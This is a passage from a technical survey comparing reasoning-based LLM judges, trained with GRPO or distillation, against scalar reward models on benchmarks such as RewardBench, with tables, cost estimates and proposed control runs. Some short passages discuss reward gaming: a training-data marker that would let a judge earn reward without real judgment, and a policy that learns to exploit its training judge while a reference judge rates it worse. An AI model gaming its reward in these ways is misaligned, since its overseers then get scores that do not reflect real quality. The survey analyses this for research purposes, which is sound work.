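Distillation was at a disadvantage in this experiment. In mathematics, imitating a stronger model's reasoning is useful because that reasoning usually leads to the right answer. Here, the right answer was set by the judgments of one 32-billion-parameter evaluator trained to predict Reddit votes. Ordinary Qwen3-32B did not have that training, so its reasoning could help only to the extent that its judgments matched the evaluator's. GRPO rewarded agreement with the evaluator directly.

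The weak result for self-training is more informative, because that method also used the labels. But it used them only to discard failures, and then trained the model to repeat reasoning it could already produce. GRPO also makes the reasoning behind wrong verdicts less likely. Huang and colleagues similarly found that, with Llama, supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments scored 74.8% on RewardBench, 9.3 points below GRPO. They too attribute the difference to learning from negative examples.

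Even so, much of the 23-point gain comes from the labels. Raychev and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train answer-only judges on the same labels. At every size, these judges were much more accurate than the untrained models but less accurate than the thinking judges trained with GRPO.

### Reasoning compared with a direct verdict

Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts alone is the simplest way to use preference labels, and it produces an answer-only judge. A judge trained with GRPO differs from that judge in both learning method and use of reasoning, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of either difference.

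*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) includes a comparison that holds the starting model fixed. The researchers trained R1-distilled Qwen models with GRPO and the same reward as RM-R1. Their full collection has about 420,000 preference pairs. As a control, they trained the same models on the same data to give a verdict without reasoning. They call this control DirectJudge and do not specify its training loss. The table shows RewardBench accuracy.

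| Category | DirectJudge, 7 billion | With reasoning, 7 billion | DirectJudge, 32 billion | With reasoning, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Chat Hard | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Average | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The reasoning judges beat DirectJudge by 2.0 points at the smaller size and 0.8 at the larger, entirely because of the Reasoning category. On the other three categories, DirectJudge leads by 0.8 and 1.4 points. Pooling all the pairs raises the reasoning judges' advantage to about 4.2 and 3.1 points. On PandaLM Test, a set of pairs with human labels, the reasoning judges' agreement with people was 2.6 and 2.1 points higher.

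The paper's tables do not give the starting models' accuracy, but the researchers compared the style of reasoning before and after training by counting outputs that contained certain phrases. After training, 63% of the 32-billion-parameter judge's outputs contained phrases such as "wait" or "verify", up from 53%, and 41% contained phrases such as "alternatively", up from 34%. Phrases about breaking down the problem fell from 17% to 8%. These are modest shifts in habits the model already had, and the counts don't measure whether its second thoughts were sound.

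Huang and colleagues' results for direct verdicts vary widely between models. Their Qwen model reached 83.5% on RewardBench after supervised fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 verdicts, only 1.8 points behind GRPO. With the same method and data, Llama fell to 54.6%, far below its untrained score. That run evidently failed, so its 29.5-point gap with GRPO is weak evidence of how good a properly tuned direct judge would be.

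### RM-R1's two stages taken apart

RM-R1's instruct branch is first trained to imitate stronger models' explanations, then trained with GRPO. According to Chen and colleagues, imitation gives the judge the reasoning skills it needs, and reinforcement learning corrects its tendency to overfit the patterns in those explanations.

They tested the design on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is larger than the small models considered here. In the ablation, they began with reinforcement learning alone and added the other parts one at a time. "Rubrics" adds an instruction for the judge to write criteria, and "task types" adds a further instruction to sort chat tasks from reasoning tasks and solve the reasoning tasks itself. The figures are RewardBench percentages.

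| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| The same, with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| The same, with rubrics and task types | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

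Reinforcement learning alone improved difficult chat and reasoning tasks more than Chen and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They write that "RL training alone is insufficient" and that it only slightly improves these tasks, but with the plain prompt it raised Chat Hard by 7.2 points and Reasoning by 8.1. It supplied 3.7 of the 5.6 points that RM-R1 gained overall, and the better prompts brought that to 5.0. Distillation added the last 0.6 points, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

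Even those 0.6 points depend on how RewardBench weights its categories. Adding distillation raised Chat by 3.0 points (about 11 of its 358 pairs) and lowered Reasoning by 1.1 points (about 16 of its 1,431). If every pair counts equally, distillation made no difference to the total. The drop in Reasoning contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that distillation improved performance "across all axes".

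Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning, on the same 32-billion-parameter model, covers three benchmarks and gives a different picture.

| Training | Data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on verdicts | All pairs | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Distillation, then fine-tuning on verdicts | All pairs | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | All pairs | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |
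| Fine-tuning on verdicts | Distillation pairs | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Distillation only | Distillation pairs | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |

On RewardBench, fine-tuning on verdicts reached 90.9%, within half a point of RM-R1 and above reinforcement learning with the plain prompt. RM-R1 beats fine-tuning on verdicts by 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB, so the ablation used the benchmark on which the methods differ least. Nobody has reported results for reinforcement learning without distillation on the other two.

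Most of the advantage on RMB comes from reasoning rather than reinforcement learning. The distilled judge scored 72.0% before reinforcement learning, and training it with reinforcement learning on 64,000 more pairs added only one point. Fine-tuning the distilled judge on verdicts instead lowered its score to 65.4%, perhaps because it learned to skip its reasoning. Averaged over the three benchmarks, reinforcement learning added about two points to the distilled judge's score.

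How much reinforcement learning helps thus depends on the training that comes before it. Chen and colleagues' two tables together give RewardBench results for all four combinations, and Huang and colleagues report the same four for their Llama judge.

| Judge | Neither | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32 billion | 85.8% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
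| Think-J from Llama, 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.5% | 80.8% | 84.1% |

In RM-R1, reinforcement learning added 5.0 points without imitation and 2.4 points after it. In Think-J, it added 12.0 and 7.6 points, respectively. Imitation and reinforcement learning seem to produce some of the same improvements, so whichever comes second adds less. In both studies, reinforcement learning alone did better than imitation alone, but it also used far more training pairs. The RM-R1 figures for reinforcement learning without imitation include the effect of the better prompts, because the ablation has no row for the untrained model with each prompt.

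Chen and colleagues add a theoretical argument for the second stage. Suppose a judge can rely on a sound feature of an answer or on a superficial one, and let $D$ be the event that the two disagree. Researchers usually keep only good outputs for imitation. If disagreements are more common among the bad outputs than among the good ones, then

$$P(D\mid\text{good})<P(D)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the outputs are good and that the features disagree in 5% of the good outputs and 25% of the bad ones. A model that imitates only good outputs then trains on disagreements 5% of the time. During reinforcement learning, that rises to 15%, which gives the model more chances to learn that the superficial feature fails. This difference follows from assuming that the features disagree more often in bad outputs, so the argument depends on that assumption. The argument also fits RM-R1 imperfectly,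 because Chen and colleagues had o3 correct the wrong explanations instead of discarding them, which kept the difficult pairs in the imitation data.

### The unstable run without distillation

Small models may need imitation more than large ones. Chen and colleagues say that weaker models trained with reinforcement learning alone often fail to find good rubrics for chat tasks. Their evidence about stability comes from two runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Without distillation, the judge's outputs grew steadily longer as it learned to reason, but the reward dropped sharply near the end of training. After distillation, the outputs started long, shortened and then lengthened again, while the reward rose smoothly.

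Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause of the drop, but a judge that overfits its training pairs would normally keep earning high rewards on them, so another kind of instability seems more likely. The two runs also used different rewards. The run without distillation earned up to one point for the verdict and one for the format, while the other earned 1 or −1 for the verdict alone. A collapse in formatting could therefore have lowered the curve for the run without distillation even if the judge's preferences had stayed the same.

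Researchers have trained small judges without distillation, so a single unstable run doesn't show that such judges need it. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 directly from an 8-billion-parameter instruct model, and Huang and colleagues' Llama judge gained 12 points without any imitation training. Raychev and colleagues also skipped imitation training with Qwen3-4B, although that model already had a thinking mode.

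### Verdicts that the program can't read

An untrained model sometimes gives its verdict in the wrong format or gives none at all. If a share $u$ of its verdicts are unreadable and count as wrong, and it is right on a share $a$ of the rest, its measured accuracy is $(1-u)a$. With $a=70\%$ and $u=20\%$, that is 56%. Training that only fixed the format would raise measured accuracy by 14 points without improving the model's judgment.

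Other ways of handling unreadable verdicts also have drawbacks. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tries four extraction rules in turn and treats the verdict as missing if all of them fail. Leaving out missing verdicts gives 70% in the example, but this overstates the model's accuracy if the missing verdicts tend to be on difficult pairs. Replacing them with coin flips gives 66%. A paper can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the share of readable verdicts next to the accuracy.

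J1's results contain an indirect sign of the problem. If a judge gives readable verdicts in both orders of a pair and is right in exactly one, it must have changed its choice. The share of pairs it got right in exactly one order is $a_1+a_2-2c$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are its accuracies in the two orders and $c$ is the share it got right in both. For untrained Llama on JudgeBench, this is $67.4+42.3-2(32.3)$, or 45.1%, but Whitehouse and colleagues report that it changed its choice on 37.4% of pairs. The 7.7-point difference presumably comes from pairs where it gave no usable verdict in one of the orders. For J1, the difference is 2.8 points. If half of those missing verdicts had been right, J1's gain in position-consistent accuracy would be about 7 points instead of 9.7.

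Format also mattered a great deal in Think-J, where a badly formatted judgment loses half a point. Without that penalty, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge fell from 85.3% to 81.6% on RewardBench, and the 32-billion-parameter one fell from 90.5% to 79.4%, below the 86.5% it had scored before any training. Whitehouse and colleagues found no benefit from a format reward, so its importance appears to depend on the model and the setup.

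### A weak prompt for the starting model

Giving the starting model a bad prompt also makes the gain from training look larger. Huang and colleagues tested untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two prompts. It scored 68.8% on RewardBench when it answered directly and 58.8% when it reasoned first. They used the higher score as the baseline and reported a gain of 15.3 points. Using the lower score, which might seem the natural choice because the trained judge also reasons first, would have raised the gain to 25.3 points.

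Better prompts and repeated scoring can improve a judge model a lot without any training. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested GPT and Claude models on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, leaving out the Ties domain. They added one sentence to the prompt stating what mattered for that type of task, such as valid reasoning in mathematics. They also had the models score each answer eight times and averaged the scores. GPT-5.4 rose from 71.7% to 74.7% with the extra sentence, 81.5% with repeated scoring, and 83.6% with both.

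The headline gain of 13.5 points seems to come from comparing a smaller model with both improvements to a larger one with neither. GPT-5.4 gained 11.9 points. Smaller models benefited more. GPT-5.4 mini rose 16.7 points with both improvements, from about 64.8% to 81.5%.

Part of the benefit of averaging repeated scores comes from breaking ties. Lail and Markham count a tie for first place as wrong, and GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of prompts with one score per answer but on only 4.5% with the average of eight. If every tie had been between the right answer and one wrong answer, breaking ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 81.9% with one score and 83.7% with eight, a gain of less than two points instead of 9.8. These results concern closed models that score one answer at a time, so they can't be subtracted from the gains of a pairwise 8-billion-parameter judge. They do show that an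 untrained judge with one prompt and one sample is a weak baseline.

A consistent bias can also hide a judge's ability. Li points out that a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a user with some labeled examples can learn to reverse its verdicts. Few untrained judges are that bad, but a small labeled set can also correct milder biases, such as a preference for the first answer.

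### Training data that resembles the test

If a judge trains on pairs that also appear in the test, its score partly measures memorization. Researchers can look for shared prompts by searching for long runs of identical words. It is harder to decide what to do about training pairs that are new but follow the test's conventions.

The Skywork preference data is important because RM-R1, *Reward Reasoning Model* and Think-J all draw on it. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) selected about 82,000 pairs from public datasets and used the RewardBench leaderboard to show the selection's value. In the safety pairs, the preferred response is a refusal when the prompt is harmful and a real answer when it is harmless. RewardBench's Safety category follows the same rule, so a judge can score higher there by learning this convention. Fine-tuning on verdicts would also teach the convention,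 which is another reason to train a control on the same pairs.

The labels for about 73% of the Skywork pairs come from the scalar reward model ArmoRM. A judge trained on these pairs, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, partly learns to match ArmoRM's judgments.

Chen and colleagues also removed a flawed part of the data, roughly 30% of the set, before training. In that part, the rejected answers consistently contained a marker that opens a new turn in a conversation, and the chosen answers did not. A judge could earn full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, which would raise its training accuracy without helping on a clean test.

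J1's training pairs and the PPE Correctness test both include MATH problems, which allows a rough check on the effect of shared subject matter. The judge gained 7.1 points on the MATH part of the test but 9.3 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. It gained only 1.2 to 3.0 points on graduate-level science, programming and instruction following. Leaving out MATH lowers the average gain from 4.5 points to 3.8, so practice on the same kind of problem explains little of the average gain.

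### Choosing the checkpoint on the test

Whitehouse and colleagues chose among their training checkpoints by overall accuracy on RewardBench, which was also one of their test sets. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score would be about 0.8 points too high on average.

The effect of checkpoint choice is trivial compared with J1's 16.2-point gain over its starting model on RewardBench, but not compared with its 2.7-point lead over EvalPlanner. J1 leads EvalPlanner by more on the other five test sets, so checkpoint choice can't be the main reason for its lead.

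The same problem arises when researchers choose settings. Huang and colleagues tried five combinations of reward weights for each Qwen model and featured the versions with the highest RewardBench scores. Their main results also report the better of the offline and online versions. However, they show the separate results too, so readers can make the fairer comparison.

### Random rewards

A stricter control keeps the entire training procedure but removes the information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues replaced the usual answer check with a random reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by about 21 points on MATH500, compared with about 29 points with correct rewards. Llama models did not show a similar improvement.

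With a random reward, every output has the same expected advantage, so the average update should be close to zero. Shao and colleagues traced the improvement to GRPO's clipping, which tends to reinforce outputs that are already likely. For this Qwen model, those included solutions that used code, which helped. Later in 2025, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues) proposed memorization as another explanation, citing signs that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH500 problems during pretraining. In its tests on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

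None of the judge studies compared above reports a run with random rewards, which matters because most of their judges start from Qwen models. The closest substitute is Raychev and colleagues' self-training run, which reinforced the model's existing reasoning and raised agreement by only 0.7 points. It therefore seems unlikely that GRPO's 23-point gain came merely from reinforcing existing reasoning. RM-R1's largest gain, in RewardBench's Reasoning category, is more open to doubt because that category consists of the kinds of problems on which random rewards have raised scores.

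Researchers can randomize a judge's reward by flipping a coin for each judgment, which removes all information, or by assigning each pair a random label and rewarding agreement with it. With random labels, a judge that is right with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $\tfrac{1}{2}q+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)=\tfrac{1}{2}$, so better judging does not increase its reward. But an unreadable verdict still gets no reward, so the judge can learn to format its output. The difference between training with true labels and training with random labels therefore measures what the judge learned from the labels themselves.

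### A minimal set of control runs

The runs below would separate most of these effects for one starting model. All of them should use the same pairs, and those with a reasoning judge should also use the same prompt. Researchers should choose settings and checkpoints on held-out pairs and use the benchmarks only once, at the end.

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Starting model with the final prompt | The baseline, with the share of readable verdicts |
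| Starting model with its best prompt and a majority vote over eight samples | What users can get without training |
| Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts | What the labels teach without reasoning |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct judgments | What the labels teach without learning from mistakes |
| Reinforcement learning with random labels | The effect of format and of the training procedure |
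| Reinforcement learning with true labels | The full gain |

A recipe that begins with distillation also needs a run of the distilled judge before reinforcement learning. That judge should replace the starting model in the last two rows.

The two kinds of reinforcement learning run use the most compute, and they also need repeating. Suppose, for illustration, that scores on RewardBench vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With three runs of each kind, the difference between their mean scores would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. That would be small enough to detect a 5-point gain from the labels easily, but too large to settle whether RM-R1's last 0.6 points came from distillation.

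## Comparison with scalar reward models of similar size

The control runs above compare a judge with other versions of itself, but a developer could also choose a scalar reward model, which uses less compute because it reads each answer once and writes nothing. *Open Rubric System* (2026) says scalar models are still the standard choice for training policies on human preferences, although they can fail on data unlike their training set. A judge that writes hundreds of tokens per verdict should be more accurate than a scalar model to justify the extra compute, but at similar sizes it often isn't.

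### DeepSeek's two 27-billion-parameter models

The most closely matched comparison uses larger models than those considered here. Liu and colleagues built a judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, and a scalar model, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, on Google's Gemma-2-27B. Whitehouse and colleagues list both with 237,000 training examples, and list PPE scores of 67.5% for the scalar model and 62.2% for the judge.

The scalar model scored higher than the judge on PPE with much less training data. It trained only on the judge's 237,000 reinforcement learning examples, minus those with a single answer. The judge had already gone through a much larger supervised stage, which included general instructions. When Liu and colleagues left these out, the fine-tuned judge's average over four benchmarks fell from 68.8% to 63.3%.

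It did not win everywhere, as the breakdown shows.

| Test | Scalar model | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| PPE Correctness | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| RMB, helpfulness pairs | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| RMB, helpfulness lists | 64.0% | 62.3% |
| RMB, harmlessness pairs | 51.0% | 76.1% |
| RMB, harmlessness lists | 33.6% | 57.0% |

More than half of the scalar model's lead on PPE Correctness comes from programming, where it scored 68.8% and the judge scored 50.1%. Without programming, its lead falls from 6.9 points to 4.0. Always picking the shorter program would score about 69%, so the scalar model may simply have learned to prefer short code.

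The scalar model did no better than guessing on harmlessness. This may be because it was not instruction-tuned. The DeepSeek judges started from pretrained models and were trained on general instructions during fine-tuning, but the scalar model seems to have had no such stage. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments, a Llama-based scalar model scored about 20 points lower on safety without instruction tuning. The judge's advantage on harmlessness may therefore come more from its extra training than from its written reasoning.

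In the RewardBench results, either the totals or the category scores of the scalar model and DeepSeek-PairRM-27B are swapped. The scalar model's printed total is 81.7%, but its four category scores average 87.1%, and the reverse is true for DeepSeek-PairRM-27B. The judge scored 86.0%. With either set of category scores, the scalar model is about 8 points ahead of the judge on Chat Hard and at least 12 points behind on Safety. Its average over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE is 68.6% or 70.0%, depending on which total is correct, compared with 69.9% for the judge.

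### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained scalar and generative reward models from the same small Llama models on the same 400,000 preference pairs. Their generative model reads both answers and predicts a single letter without reasoning first, and it was not trained with reinforcement learning. They tested it on 1,000 pairs held out from the training dataset, on RewardBench, and on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

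| Starting model | Design | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Scalar | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Generative | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |

The scalar models did better on familiar data, and the generative models did better on unfamiliar data. With 1,000 pairs, each familiar-data score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so either scalar lead could be due to chance, though both comparisons favor the scalar model. The RewardBench gaps of about 6 points are less likely to be due to chance.

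Reasoning can't explain the generative models' advantage, because they wrote none. The training objective hardly differs either. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the model's raw outputs for the two letters and A is correct, the generative loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with $z_A$ and $z_B$ in place of the two scores. Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that a scalar model overfits more easily because it maps each answer directly to a score. They suggest that reading the prompt and both answers together is a harder task, which forces the model to generalize.

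Two changes improved the generative model further. It first learned to write pairs of answers without any preference labels. It was then trained with label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90% certain by adding $0.1(z_A-z_B)$ to the loss. The loss is lowest when the model gives the labeled answer a probability of 90%, so training stops widening the gap beyond that point. Together, the changes raised the 8-billion-parameter model to 85.1% on RewardBench and 70.4% on familiar data. With smoothing alone, it reached only 80.7% on RewardBench.

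### How far better data takes a scalar model

The scalar model in *GRAM* was a weak baseline, scoring 74.1% on RewardBench. In July 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a scalar model from the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and it scored 96.4%. The main difference was the training data they used for their Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and cleaned them in two stages. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels, using search engines to check facts and a language model to run code. The researchers then trained a reward model and found the checked pairs it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. For each one, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs, which a group of language models labeled using human-labeled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of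 this produced about a million pairs.

The second stage needed no further human work. The language models judged a pair again only if the best reward model so far disagreed with its existing label. The researchers also trained a second reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to filter the labels. About 26 million pairs remained.

The human checks mattered most. In an experiment on the first round, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the answers added 0.4 points, while those with the full guidelines and tools added 3.2. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model.

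The table compares three of the eight Skywork models with judges trained by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 85.7% | 73.4% | 60.3% | 59.2% | – |
| J1-Llama-70B | 70 billion | 93.3% | 82.7% | 66.3% | 72.9% | – |
| RM-R1, from an instruct model | 32 billion | 91.4% | 79.1% | – | – | 73.0% |
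| Branch-and-rethink | 8 billion | 91.0% | 85.0% | – | – | 71.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 85.2% | 74.4% | 65.3% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 93.7% | 82.6% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 96.4% | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.4% | 86.4% |

The smallest Skywork model has less than a tenth of the parameters of J1-Llama-8B, but roughly matches it on RewardBench and beats it on the other three tests they share. The Llama version of Skywork, a scalar model built from the same starting model as J1-Llama-8B, leads it by 11 to 24 points. However, the Skywork model was trained on over a thousand times as many pairs as J1's 22,000, so this is mainly a comparison of training data.

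Scores are closer for judges built on Qwen3-8B. The branch-and-rethink judge from Jiao and colleagues beats the Skywork version by 2.4 points on RM-Bench but trails it by 2.7 on RewardBench and 9.4 on RMB. The RMB gap may partly reflect whose preferences each model learned, because GPT-4 labeled that benchmark and language models also labeled many public preference datasets. A pool of 40 million public pairs is also more likely than a small training set to contain material similar to the benchmarks.

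A year later, the Skywork models were still hard to beat. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists the Llama version with an average of 85.6% over RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 77.2% for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Of the trained judges it lists, only the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge rewarded for its reasons as well as its verdict scores higher on JudgeBench (82.0% against 80.0%). Newer scalar models don't always do better. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) reports only 66.9% on RM-Bench for a scalar Gemma 2 9B trained on the older Skywork data, 7.5 points below the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the new data.

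Even smaller models can do well on narrow tasks. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) started from ModernBERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides. The model reads both answers and fills in a 0 or 1 after "The better option is choice". This worked better than adding a scoring layer. With 400 million parameters, the model averaged 86.4% on RewardBench and scored 91.2% on the Reasoning category, slightly above a 70-billion-parameter scalar model.

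But the 86.4% comes from three separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, so a user would need to know which model to use for each prompt. A single model trained on all three reached only 75.6%. Pan also merged the two chat categories before averaging, which makes the overall score hard to compare with ordinary RewardBench scores.

### The cost of a judgment

Suppose a question has 100 tokens and each of two answers has 400. The following totals use the lengths that Whitehouse and colleagues report for J1 and exclude the judge's instructions.

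| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, each answer once | 1,000 | 0 |
| Pairwise judge, one order | 900 | 500 |
| Pairwise judge, both orders | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Pointwise judge, each answer once | 1,000 | 600 to 800 |
| Pairwise judge, 32 votes in one order | 900 | 16,000 |

Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so one pairwise judgment requires only about 1.4 times the scalar model's arithmetic. The difference in waiting time is much larger because a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time. With 32 votes, the arithmetic rises to about 17 times the scalar model's.

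Pairwise judging also requires a lot of computation when there are many answers. To choose the best of 16, a scalar model scores each answer once, for 16 scores in total. A pairwise judge can keep the current winner and compare it with each remaining answer, which takes 15 judgments, or 30 if each pair is judged in both orders. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 judgments, in which the judge generates about 120,000 tokens.

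*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) also points out that computation used to judge sampled answers could instead generate more answers to choose from. A fair comparison therefore gives both designs the same total budget for generating and judging answers.

### What voting buys

Voting can help a judge, which can reason differently each time, but not a scalar model, which always gives an answer the same score. With 32 votes, J1-Llama-8B's overall PPE score rose from 59.8% to 61.3%. Half the gain on PPE Correctness came from math problems, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.6%. On human preferences, voting added only 0.3 points.

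J1's majority vote over 32 samples was right on 61.9% of the PPE Correctness pairs. If the votes were independent and each were right 59.2% of the time, the majority would be right about 85% of the time. Most of J1's mistakes must therefore recur from one sample to the next, so more votes can't remove them.

DeepSeek-GRM appears to gain more. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 67.9% with one random sample to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. But a single judgment generated by always choosing the most likely next token scored 69.9%, so the practical gain from 32 votes is 1.1 points.

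Liu and colleagues improved their results by adding a second, scalar model that scores each written judgment. They kept the best 16 of 32 judgments and added up their scores, which raised the average to 72.8%. On PPE, this system scored only 65.2%, below the 67.5% of the scalar model alone. Keeping only the best judgment raised PPE Correctness from 63.2% to 65.2% but lowered RMB from 70.3% to 65.2%. Relying more on the added model thus moved the results toward the strengths and weaknesses of DeepSeek's scalar reward model.

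### Reasoning only when the model is uncertain

A judge could also save its reasoning for difficult cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang et al., April 2026) proposes a method for this called E-GRM. The model first gives five quick answers with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

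On the MATH dataset, 58% of the problems needed no written reasoning. E-GRM raised accuracy from 69.1% to 78.4% and cut the average time from 3.6 to 2.2 seconds compared with a model that always reasons. The scoring model accounts for much of the accuracy gain, since replacing it with a majority vote lowered accuracy to 72.8%.

The paper's text claims savings of 62% in time and 49% in computation, but its table shows only 39% and 34%. The 49% matches the extra computation the same system needs when it always reasons, which is a different comparison. The paper also reports the same accuracy, 78.4%, for both a 7-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model on MATH, and again for a separate set of 500 problems, so these figures need confirmation.

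Agreement among quick answers is also weaker evidence of correctness for a verdict than for a math answer. If five verdicts were random choices between A and B, at least four would match 37.5% of the time, whereas five random guesses at a number would rarely match. Quick answers can also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer text, and the judge would then skip its reasoning in cases where it might help.

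The 7-billion-parameter E-GRM scored 85.3% on RewardBench, 70.1% on RM-Bench and 67.7% on RMB. Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model does about as well on RewardBench and better on RM-Bench and RMB. Other attempts to use uncertainty have come closer to the performance of scalar models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which combines the two designs, lists an 8-billion-parameter model called Uncertainty-Router at 91.6% on RewardBench and 81.9% on RM-Bench. Both scores are slightly below those of Skywork's Qwen3-8B version.

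### Which tasks and budgets favor each design

For general chat and large numbers of judgments, the evidence favors a scalar model trained on well-checked data. At 8 billion parameters or fewer, it is more accurate on most benchmarks and takes the least compute to run. Jiao and colleagues note that JudgeLRM-7B, an early reasoning judge, averaged only 64.3% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, behind even the weaker scalar models in their comparison.

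The case for written reasoning is strongest on problems that a model can work through. JudgeBench shows this most clearly, although the reasoning models here are large, general-purpose ones.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% |

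The scalar model does better on knowledge, because longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact, and worse on reasoning and coding. The coding set has only 42 pairs, and o3-mini leads by nine of them. For small models, the best evidence is still *Reward Reasoning Model*, which found that reasoning before the verdict helped mainly with math and code. A judge can also read a reference answer when one is available, and doing so raised DeepSeek-GRM's score on PPE Correctness far above that of its scalar counterpart.

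*GRAM* supports using a generative model when test data differ from the training data, but one that answers with a single letter may be enough. Such a model also suits users with few labels. After fine-tuning on 5,000 labeled pairs of summaries, a *GRAM* model judged summaries with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for a model trained only on those pairs.

To limit compute, a scalar model could score most pairs and a reasoning judge could handle difficult math, code and logic. It is less certain that a small judge trained by reinforcement learning would be worth the extra compute on those harder pairs, because none of these studies trains both such a judge and a scalar model from the same starting model on exactly the same data.

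## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

A benchmark measures how often a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers correctly. During training, the policy keeps generating new answers, and more of them resemble those the reward model scored highly. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates stories with a dramatic first line. On a benchmark, it may misrank a few pairs as a result. During training, the policy can learn to open every story that way, and the error then affects almost every comparison.

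Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a thinking judge of the same size and had a larger reference judge rate the policy's stories too. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the judge it trained with rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. These are Elo ratings, so only differences between ratings by the same judge are meaningful. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. By the reference judge's ratings, the stories from step 320 would beat those from step 460 about 85% of the time.

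### How a judge's errors reach the policy

In online DPO, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy is updated on that pair before it writes the next ones. Let $y^+$ be the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. Training measures how much more the policy favors $y^+$ than a frozen copy of itself does:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

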